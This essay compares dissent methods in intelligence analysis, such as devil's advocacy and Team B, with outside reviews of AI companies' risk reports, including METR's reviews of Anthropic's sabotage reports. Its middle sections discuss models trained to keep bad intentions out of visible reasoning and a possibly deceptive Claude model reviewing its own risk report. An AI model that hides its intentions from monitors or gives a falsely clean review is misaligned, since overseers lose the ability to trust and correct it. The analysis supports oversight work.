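Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published one of the best-known experiments on devil's advocacy in 1986. They had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members criticised the plan that the other half had made. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members built a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

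Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. But the students in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. That would matter to an AI company whose assessors must work together again on the next model a month or two later.

Charles Schwenk pooled the existing experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. Schweiger's groups produced the best assumptions with dialectical inquiry, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which tested 25 groups on a complicated planning task. Their devil's advocacy groups also took longer to finish.

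An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic, at least for students planning a business strategy. An imaginary company has no known right strategy, so "better" here depends on graders' opinions of the students' work.

### When the critic doesn't mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. In one of their 2001 experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should get and learned that two others agreed with her that the amount should be low. A third person either agreed too or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance and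 used the same ones for the dissenter in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. Sincere dissent led people to think for themselves more about both sides.

In a second experiment, the researchers counted and graded people's proposed solutions, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissenters did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one known to agree with the position he had been told to argue. If this result holds in real organisations, making a sincere doubter the official devil's advocate could weaken that person's influence.

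Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. There is also a statistical reason to take sincere dissenters more seriously. Suppose 5% of an agency's estimates are wrong. A devil's advocate objects to all the wrong ones and to 90% of the right ones, because objecting is the job. After an objection, the chance that the estimate is wrong is

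0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%,

which is hardly a change. Now suppose a colleague objects to half of the wrong estimates and only 5% of the right ones. After her objection, the chance is

0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 34%.

Listeners can reasonably respond differently to the same words from a colleague who disagrees and from an assigned devil's advocate, because only the colleague's decision to speak is evidence. The advocate has to rely entirely on the quality of the argument.

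A sincere dissenter can be useful even when wrong. In another experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and could find the best one only by combining facts that different members held. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even when every member's favourite was wrong, presumably because they had to explain their choices to each other.

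Managers can't order people to disagree sincerely, but they can find out whether assessors already disagree by asking each for a private estimate before the first meeting. They could then invite whoever is furthest from the average to speak first. If everybody gives the same estimate, assigning a critic may be the best option left.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

To test ACH, Dhami and colleagues recruited 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half learned the technique in a half-day session. All 50 then had to work out which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, the exact frequency of each fact in each tribe, and the sizes of the tribes. The correct answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

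Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group. The samples were too small to show whether training helped or hurt, since the results are compatible with a benefit or a harm of 20 percentage points.

The analysts' written work is more informative, and it shows that training changed some habits. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained ones, and 15 checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one. But only five followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. All but one marked the evidence inconsistently, for example by treating similar percentages differently.

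ACH also includes no guidance on base rates, or how common each possibility was before the evidence was considered. Only three trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 untrained ones. This was a serious omission because the 12 facts fitted the Acanda tribe about as well as they fitted the Conda, but the Acanda made up 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. An AI assessor would make the same mistake by weighing a model's test results without asking how often similar models had turned out to be dangerous.

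Other tests have been about as discouraging. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Her experiment would probably have detected a large benefit, but had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

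Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The probabilities given by those who used ACH were no more coherent than those given by people who didn't. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the most favourable result. In its study of 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among those without experience as analysts, but it didn't make people more willing to switch hypotheses.

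These results may be partly because the participants had little bias to correct. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues let 191 law students choose six of 24 questions to ask about a criminal suspect. The students mostly chose questions that might clear him, whether or not they used ACH. When researchers gave similar puzzles to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, only 19% relied entirely on supporting evidence and 66% weighed the evidence on both sides.

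The CIA analysts who thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges had a stronger bias than these participants, having spent a year telling a president that they were right. But it isn't obvious that ACH would have helped them. They had dismissed Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, so they would have marked it in Heuer's table as consistent with centrifuges, and the table would have made their view look more rigorous.

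*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by the American research organisation RAND, reviewed papers that agencies had produced and found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the others did. This is mildly encouraging, but analysts who have time for a structured technique probably also have more time to think about unusual outcomes.

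Dhami and colleagues recommend simpler methods with better evidence behind them. In a 1984 experiment, for instance, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence they disliked. An assessor could do the same in a few minutes by asking whether she would have accepted a reassuring test result as readily if it had been alarming.

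### The American plan for a permanent critic

American intelligence agencies also failed to foresee the 1973 war. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before it began, told his staff to design a system to challenge the agencies' consensus automatically. In January 1974 a member of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. According to an earlier memo, "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," but there would be disagreement over the details.

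Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, reports that Colby's staff interviewed current and former managers and produced a proposal in November 1974. Most of the managers disliked the idea of a devil's advocate. They argued that analysts should resolve disagreements while preparing a paper, and that many papers had deadlines too tight for a separate critic. Some thought that a person playing a role would take increasingly extreme positions, since everybody knew it was an act.

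The managers had a point about working out disagreements early, though this depends on junior analysts being free to disagree. The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. In the end the agencies did not create the post.

Some of the sceptics accepted structured dissent for one use: challenging a majority that was probably right when the consequences would be very serious if it was wrong. Many judgements about catastrophic risks from AI fit that description. In such cases a critic only needs to show that the danger is likely enough to justify a precaution, not that the majority is mistaken.

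### A rival team with its own bias

In 1976 the next director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outside experts compete with the government's analysts. The panels had access to the same secret evidence about the Soviet Union as the analysts. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. "Team B" usually refers to Pipes's panel.

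Its members had been chosen partly because they took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. They accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, which was a fair challenge. But they treated missing evidence as a warning. When they found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them, they suggested that it might already have deployed one. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had.

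The CIA later concluded that its estimates from this period had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. The rival team had pushed the analysts further towards that error. Its members were sincere and had access to the evidence, but this was not enough to make their dissent accurate.

Bush could have made the review fairer by appointing a second panel that expected the CIA to be too alarmed. An AI company would have the same problem if it invited only its fiercest critics, or only its admirers, to check a finding. If it published the reviewers' opinions from before they saw the evidence, readers could at least judge how much the evidence had changed their minds.

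### Israel's official critics

After 1973, Israel relied on the devil's advocate office in military intelligence, and its intelligence agencies also began competing to challenge each other's assumptions. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025) writes that the agencies may have done so largely to get politicians' attention, but he thinks the competition still improved the process. Bar is a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, so he knows the system well but isn't detached from it.

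The Agranat Commission also recommended that the prime minister have an independent intelligence adviser with a small staff. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the job and resigned after a year. Barnea (2025) reports in *Strategic Surprise* that Harkabi complained he lacked resources and the agencies didn't cooperate, and that no prime minister has had such an adviser since. Critics who depend on an organisation for evidence can do little if it withholds that evidence.

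The devil's advocate office did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack on 7 October 2023, but that alone doesn't show whether the office worked badly. Official critics can fail because they come to share the general view. Better critics would fix that problem, but their superiors could still ignore their warnings, however clear.

Barnea thinks that officers in the early hours of 7 October judged an attack unlikely, probably because they believed Hamas was deterred, and gave too little thought to the damage an attack would do. An advocate who tried to convince them that Hamas was about to attack would have had to overturn a belief they had held for years. It might have been easier to persuade them to send more troops to the border that night in case they were wrong.

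### An objection nobody has to answer

One American intelligence officer asked Colby's staff what one could do "after the Devil's Advocate cites another position", other than tell policymakers to worry. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, thought a devil's advocate would only confuse policymakers. This is a good objection to handing a busy minister two incompatible papers. It has less force if the people who wrote the main paper must first reply to the dissent in writing, because the minister can then see where the two sides disagree and why.

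The State Department's dissent on Iraq was sincere and well informed, but the CIA could leave it unanswered. If the CIA had been required to reply, it would have had to explain why the tubes so closely resembled those in Iraq's existing rockets. Even a poor explanation would have given readers something to check.

Without such a duty, an official critic can make a group more certain. In the 1960s George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed sending more American forces to Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as their in-house devil's advocate, regularly asking for his views and then feeling that they had given the case against the war a fair hearing. Nemeth's participants also built up support for their original view after listening to a devil's advocate, though in a single session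 rather than over years.

An outside review can have the same effect if the reviewers see only one side's evidence, as the CIA's contractors did before they endorsed the agency's view of the tubes. The agency could then claim outside support for a view that had not really been tested.

Some people told Colby's staff that the critic should speak before anyone wrote a paper, while others thought a challenge would be most useful once there was a draft to attack. The experiments on deadlines support an early start, because groups turned against dissenters most when time was running out, but an early critic may have little to criticise. A sensible compromise would be to ask the critic for rival explanations when testing begins, then have the same critic check whether the draft deals with them.

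Any organisation with an official critic could keep a list of the objections, the replies and any resulting changes. If ten years of objections have changed nothing, everyone has probably learned to listen to them without acting on them, although the original estimates may have been excellent.

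## Reviewers who challenge AI companies' risk reports

An internal review team, a safety committee, the board, an outside evaluator or an ordinary employee can object to an AI company's risk assessment. They can get a finding changed before release only if they see the evidence early enough and the company has some reason to wait for their objections.

### Who can hold up a release

The people with the most formal power work inside the companies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release, but the company's Preparedness Framework allows the board to reverse it. Under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can also halt a release. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability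 levels. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead.

Companies' release rules matter most when a committee can't decide. At Google DeepMind, an undecided committee holds up the release, while at OpenAI the release goes ahead unless the board acts. But all these bodies depend on what staff tell them, and outsiders rarely learn whether a committee objected.

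Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Fortune, elects a majority of its board. The trust wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but an annual commentary usually comes too late to affect a release. The trust's power to choose directors matters more, though it works slowly.

Ordinary employees have less formal power but may know more. Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it lets its technical staff read them. An engineer who worked on a safeguard could therefore notice if a report described it wrongly. Since January 2026, California law has protected the jobs of some safety staff at AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't require anyone to delay a release while checking the complaint.

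### The 2025 trial

Anthropic tried a fuller kind of review in 2025. Its staff finished a draft report on Claude Opus 4 on 20 August, three months after releasing the model, and sent it to two groups of critics, Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR. Anthropic published the report together with both reviews on 28 October.

The internal reviewers could object before publication, but neither group could affect the release because it had already happened. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for reviews that the company's policy might later require.

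METR's most useful contribution was asking Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, one of several assumptions METR asked about. A model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions instead of losing them, so innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange.

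This mistake was found without a new experiment, because someone from outside asked how the company knew what it claimed, and the company was willing to check.

METR also wanted to check whether Anthropic's written answers matched what its employees believed. It got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR couldn't verify some figures for how much effective computing power had gone into different models. A review like this can catch honest mistakes fairly well, but a company that wanted to deceive its reviewers would have had plenty of chances.

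During the review, the number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones fell from 17 to nine. Anthropic had fixed some, though a few on the final list were new. Both groups of reviewers accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues thought that more time might have settled some remaining disagreements, but they chose not to wait for consensus. They published the reviews alongside the report so that they could keep to their timetable without implying that everyone agreed.

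### Better informed, but too late

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model six days later. In its review, published on 12 March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's review of the February risk report, on automated research, came even later. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May, 92 days after the release. By then Anthropic had given selected organisations a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

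The review did improve the public record. METR expected Anthropic to correct its misleading summary of a staff survey, so it wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction, and told readers to use the first. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have learned that Anthropic had made the error.

METR's later reviews of the August report also came after the fact. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish changed over the year.

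| Report under review | When METR reviewed it | What Anthropic could do to the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Check it for confidential information |
| February 2026, automated research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Redact it or veto publication |
| August 2026, misalignment | Published 20 October 2026 | Redact it or veto publication |
| August 2026, automated research | Published 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information, but METR could say so |

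METR completed an evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In 2026 METR also published summaries of pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Such work can give a company a reason to stop, but the company decides how to respond.

METR would rather assess whole companies at regular intervals than one model at a time, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments look much more promising for judging risks from misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

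This preference makes sense because a company may use a powerful model internally well before selling it. If the danger is that a model will sabotage the company's research, a review just before public release may come too late. Anthropic's August report includes a section on review before internal use, which is a better time to challenge a finding about that danger.

Regular assessments also let reviewers work independently of launch dates. Apollo Research had only days before the release of Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. METR could spend seven weeks on its review of automated research because nobody was waiting for it. But this also means a company can release its next model before reading the review.

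Companies could give late reviews more force without making each launch wait for one. METR already labels an objection "critical" if it is likely to change a report's main conclusion. A company could promise not to release a more capable model until it had published a reply to every critical objection. This wouldn't give the reviewer a veto, because the company could release the model once it had replied.

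### What a veto can hide

Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the February report, and METR said it wanted to get rid of such vetoes. But Anthropic didn't use the veto, made no redactions, and let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. Letting METR disclose the review mattered because readers would have noticed if an expected review never appeared.

Suppose 100 reports get a secret review and another 100 get none, and a fifth of each group are seriously flawed. The reviewers find half of the flaws and raise no false alarms, so they write ten critical reviews, and the companies veto all ten. Readers now see 110 reports without a review, of which

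10 + 20 = 30

are flawed. That is about 27%, not much worse than the ordinary 20%, so the absence of a review tells readers little. If the companies had announced the reviews in advance, readers could have picked out the ten missing ones, all of which concerned flawed reports.

Anthropic kept the right to veto METR's October review of the misalignment section in its risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Even an unused veto could influence a reviewer who hoped to be invited back, but nothing METR has published shows that this happened.

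### Mostly redacted

Access improved in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

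*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees for its November study of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. On 5 November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

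This motive is reasonable and not only commercial, because a detailed account of what makes Anthropic's research faster could help a less careful company speed up. Unfortunately, the same reason applies to much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge how fast the research is going.

Under its stated approach to transparency, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, but they couldn't check whether METR had interpreted it well.

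Withholding evidence would matter less if experts agreed on how to measure these risks. A laboratory can certify that drinking water is safe without publishing every reading, because other laboratories use the same test and the same limit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of loss-of-control risk has no comparable standards, so it is too early to rely on outsiders to "verify" companies' claims. In Cotra's view, nobody can develop safety standards while depending on judgements they can't inspect. She works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity. METR's later disclosure supports her argument, since much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

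Reviews would improve if a second organisation saw the same confidential evidence and wrote its own conclusion before reading METR's. Companies could also release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, once it had lost most of its value to competitors. Neither would help outsiders contest a finding immediately, but reviewers would know that others might later check their work.

Readers depend on reviewers even when a company is unusually open. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming things it didn't have to in its 186-page August report. The report encouraged him, but only on the assumption that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

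### How independent is METR?

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, named METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Bank supervisors have state power behind them, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

Gyges also objects to METR's social and financial ties to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to these companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it does accept tokens, units of model use that the companies normally sell. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the group that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works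 at Anthropic, is married to the company's president, and helped write the first risk report that METR reviewed.

The objection about personal connections is harder to dismiss than those about free tokens and METR's small staff. METR promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove, which helps readers to discount its judgement but doesn't make that judgement impartial. Free tokens are worth money, but an evaluator can't test a model without using it. With only about 35 employees, METR can't watch everything Anthropic does, but an examiner can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample. METR had also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to grow.

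METR's published reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply flatter Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. It also thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said in its August report it hadn't crossed. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of low risk each time, though sometimes for different reasons. The risk may really have been low, but readers can't yet tell what METR would do if it thought Anthropic's main conclusion was dangerously wrong.

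I think Gyges is right that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over a release. But METR's criticism can still be useful. In 2025, METR exposed an error by asking about training, even though it had no legal power. This worked because Anthropic cooperated, so a government that wants a check on uncooperative companies would have to write reviewers' access and right to publish into law.

### Claude reviews the report about Claude

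The August risk report also contained a review by one of the models it assessed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. Staff asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note that Claude had a conflict of interest.

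A model can compare a draft with thousands of internal messages, which few outside reviewers would have the time or permission to read. If it finds a message that contradicts the draft, a person can check that message, so the objection is useful whatever the model's motives. The model can also raise the objection before the company publishes the report, although Mythos 5 had already come out in June.

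A clean review is much less useful, because the report is partly about whether models like Claude have hidden aims. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reviewing model is deceptive. An honest model finds nothing wrong with the draft 80% of the time, and a deceptive one always reports nothing. After a clean review, the chance that the model is deceptive is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6%.

A review that finds no mistakes makes it slightly more likely that the reviewing model is deceptive. Even an honest model may miss a mistake if it shares the assumptions of the people or models that wrote the draft.

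Anthropic could test how well Claude criticizes risk reports by planting false statements and omissions in old drafts and counting how many it catches. Some of these flaws should require knowledge of what happened inside the company to catch, and others should require noticing weak reasoning, since a model might be very good at searching records and still accept bad arguments too easily.

### Leaving, or staying to argue

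Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

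A resignation is more convincing than an assigned critic's objection because the person who resigns gives up a job. But it is an imprecise way to contest a finding. If Robinson was right that OpenAI's culture was broken, readers had reason to trust its safety reports less, but they still didn't know which claims to doubt. Former employees may also have agreed not to disclose the details that would make their criticism easy to check.

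On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that it may slow a company down, since building powerful models takes skilled people. People outside these companies can also advise a government or work for an evaluator without asking an employer's permission.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk. Because he stayed at the company, he could serve as one of two authors of the internal review of the 2025 pilot report, which let him read the unredacted draft and object before publication. If everyone who shared his worry left, the people reviewing the next draft would probably be easier to reassure.

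In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which weakens the complaints of those who remain. He also argued that officials who stayed on as accepted dissenters over Vietnam, such as George Ball, gave up their most effective means of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

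Before a release, an employee can still threaten to resign if the executives publish a particular finding that rules out a risk, which gives them a reason to look at it again. The threat works best if she can name the missing test and several colleagues would leave with her. If she resigns once the model is on sale, she may still warn the public, but the company will already have acted on the finding.

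## Probability and confidence ratings in intelligence

A finding is easier to challenge when its authors say how sure they are. Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to express uncertainty, and they now generally expect an important estimate to include both a probability and a confidence rating. The probability is how likely the analyst thinks the claim is to be true, and the confidence rating describes how well founded that probability is.

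Take two analysts who each see a 60% chance that a smuggling ring will use a certain port for its next shipment. One knows of 10 past shipments, six of which went through the port. The other knows of 100, of which 60 did. Then the next five shipments all go elsewhere. If both analysts simply use the share of shipments that went through the port, the one with little evidence falls to

6 ÷ 15 = 40%

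and the one with more evidence falls to

60 ÷ 105 ≈ 57%.

A customs chief who must decide tonight whether to search the port should treat the two original estimates alike, because the odds of finding something are the same in both. If she can wait for five more shipments, the difference between the analysts matters a lot, because those shipments could easily reverse the first analyst's view but would hardly change the second's.

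### From Kent's odds to Directive 203

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

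In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) proposed that analysts use a few phrases with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. In his example, a briefing officer reports a new airfield, says it is almost certainly military, and adds that the enemy could "possibly" turn it into a staging base for bombers. A commander learns from the last remark only that the chance is above zero. Many of Kent's colleagues disliked his odds, and the CIA concedes in its introduction to the essay that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

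Kent's essay did not discuss confidence. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing a percentage for each judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it soon stopped. The 2002 Iraq estimate used confidence levels without defining them, and in 2004 Congress told the agencies to express uncertainty properly. The National Intelligence University (2024) recounts this history in a paper written in about 2019. According to the paper, the agencies' first common standard, in 2007, required analysts to state a level of confidence but did not define the levels. Senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences with both a likelihood and a confidence level.

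The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in January 2015. *Analytic Standards* gives seven probability ranges and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Later amendments cover training and the official who hears analysts' complaints, and do not change the probability ranges.

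Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a similar yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, which published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
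| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps in the British scale presumably save analysts from arguing over whether something is 20% or 21% likely, but they also leave no term for an even chance. A US analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

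British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complicated and changeable the subject is. They explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Directive 203 likewise asks analysts to explain their uncertainty and to name signs that would change their minds, but it doesn't define the three levels.

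### What readers make of the words

Later researchers kept finding the problem that Kent had come across. Wark's survey for the CIA's journal, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. In a 1977 study that Richards Heuer later publicised, 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but differed widely on most of the other phrases. A reader who learns that an AI company considers a risk "very low" has the same difficulty knowing what probability is meant.

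Publishing a scale doesn't help much if readers have to look it up. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the directive's ranges 32% of the time on average. Readers who could click to open the full table, or hover over a word to see its range, did little better. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the match to 66%, although about a third of the answers still disagreed with the range printed in the sentence. David Budescu and colleagues also found, in 24 countries, that putting numbers beside the words helped people understand reports on climate change.

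In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probability estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. Intelligence officers have often worried that numbers would have the opposite effect, making leaders reckless by making guesses look scientific. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were bad at estimating.

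In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that about 94% gave a probability above 50% to events that happened or below 50% to events that didn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted. The record is impressive, but the analysts chose what to forecast, and some of the questions were easy. An analyst who predicts that a stable government will survive another six months will usually be right.

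Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found much poorer calibration among about 2,000 national security officials who answered general questions about international affairs. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. ScienceBlog reported that they were also more overconfident than the ordinary citizens who had taken part in a large forecasting project.

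The two results are compatible. The Canadians wrote about regions they studied for a living, had time to think, and worked in an office that reviewed their drafts. Friedman's officials gave quick personal answers on many subjects. An agency's procedures may therefore matter more than its staff's intuition, and a good record on familiar questions is weak evidence of how well the same people would judge a new one.

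### What confidence adds to a decision

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that a single confidence rating mixes up three things. A low rating may mean that the analyst has little reliable evidence and is relying mostly on prior beliefs, that reasonable experts disagree about the probability, or that more investigation is likely to change the estimate. The port example concerned the last of these, which they call responsiveness to new information.

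The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the distinction matters. In the autumn of 2010, American officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring, they had tried every practical method without identifying him. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Morell told Obama that his experience with the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

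The evidence was still circumstantial and the experts still disagreed, so an analyst could fairly have reported low confidence in both the autumn and the spring. But by the time Obama ordered the raid in the spring, there was little more to learn, and each week of waiting made it more likely that the people in the compound would leave.

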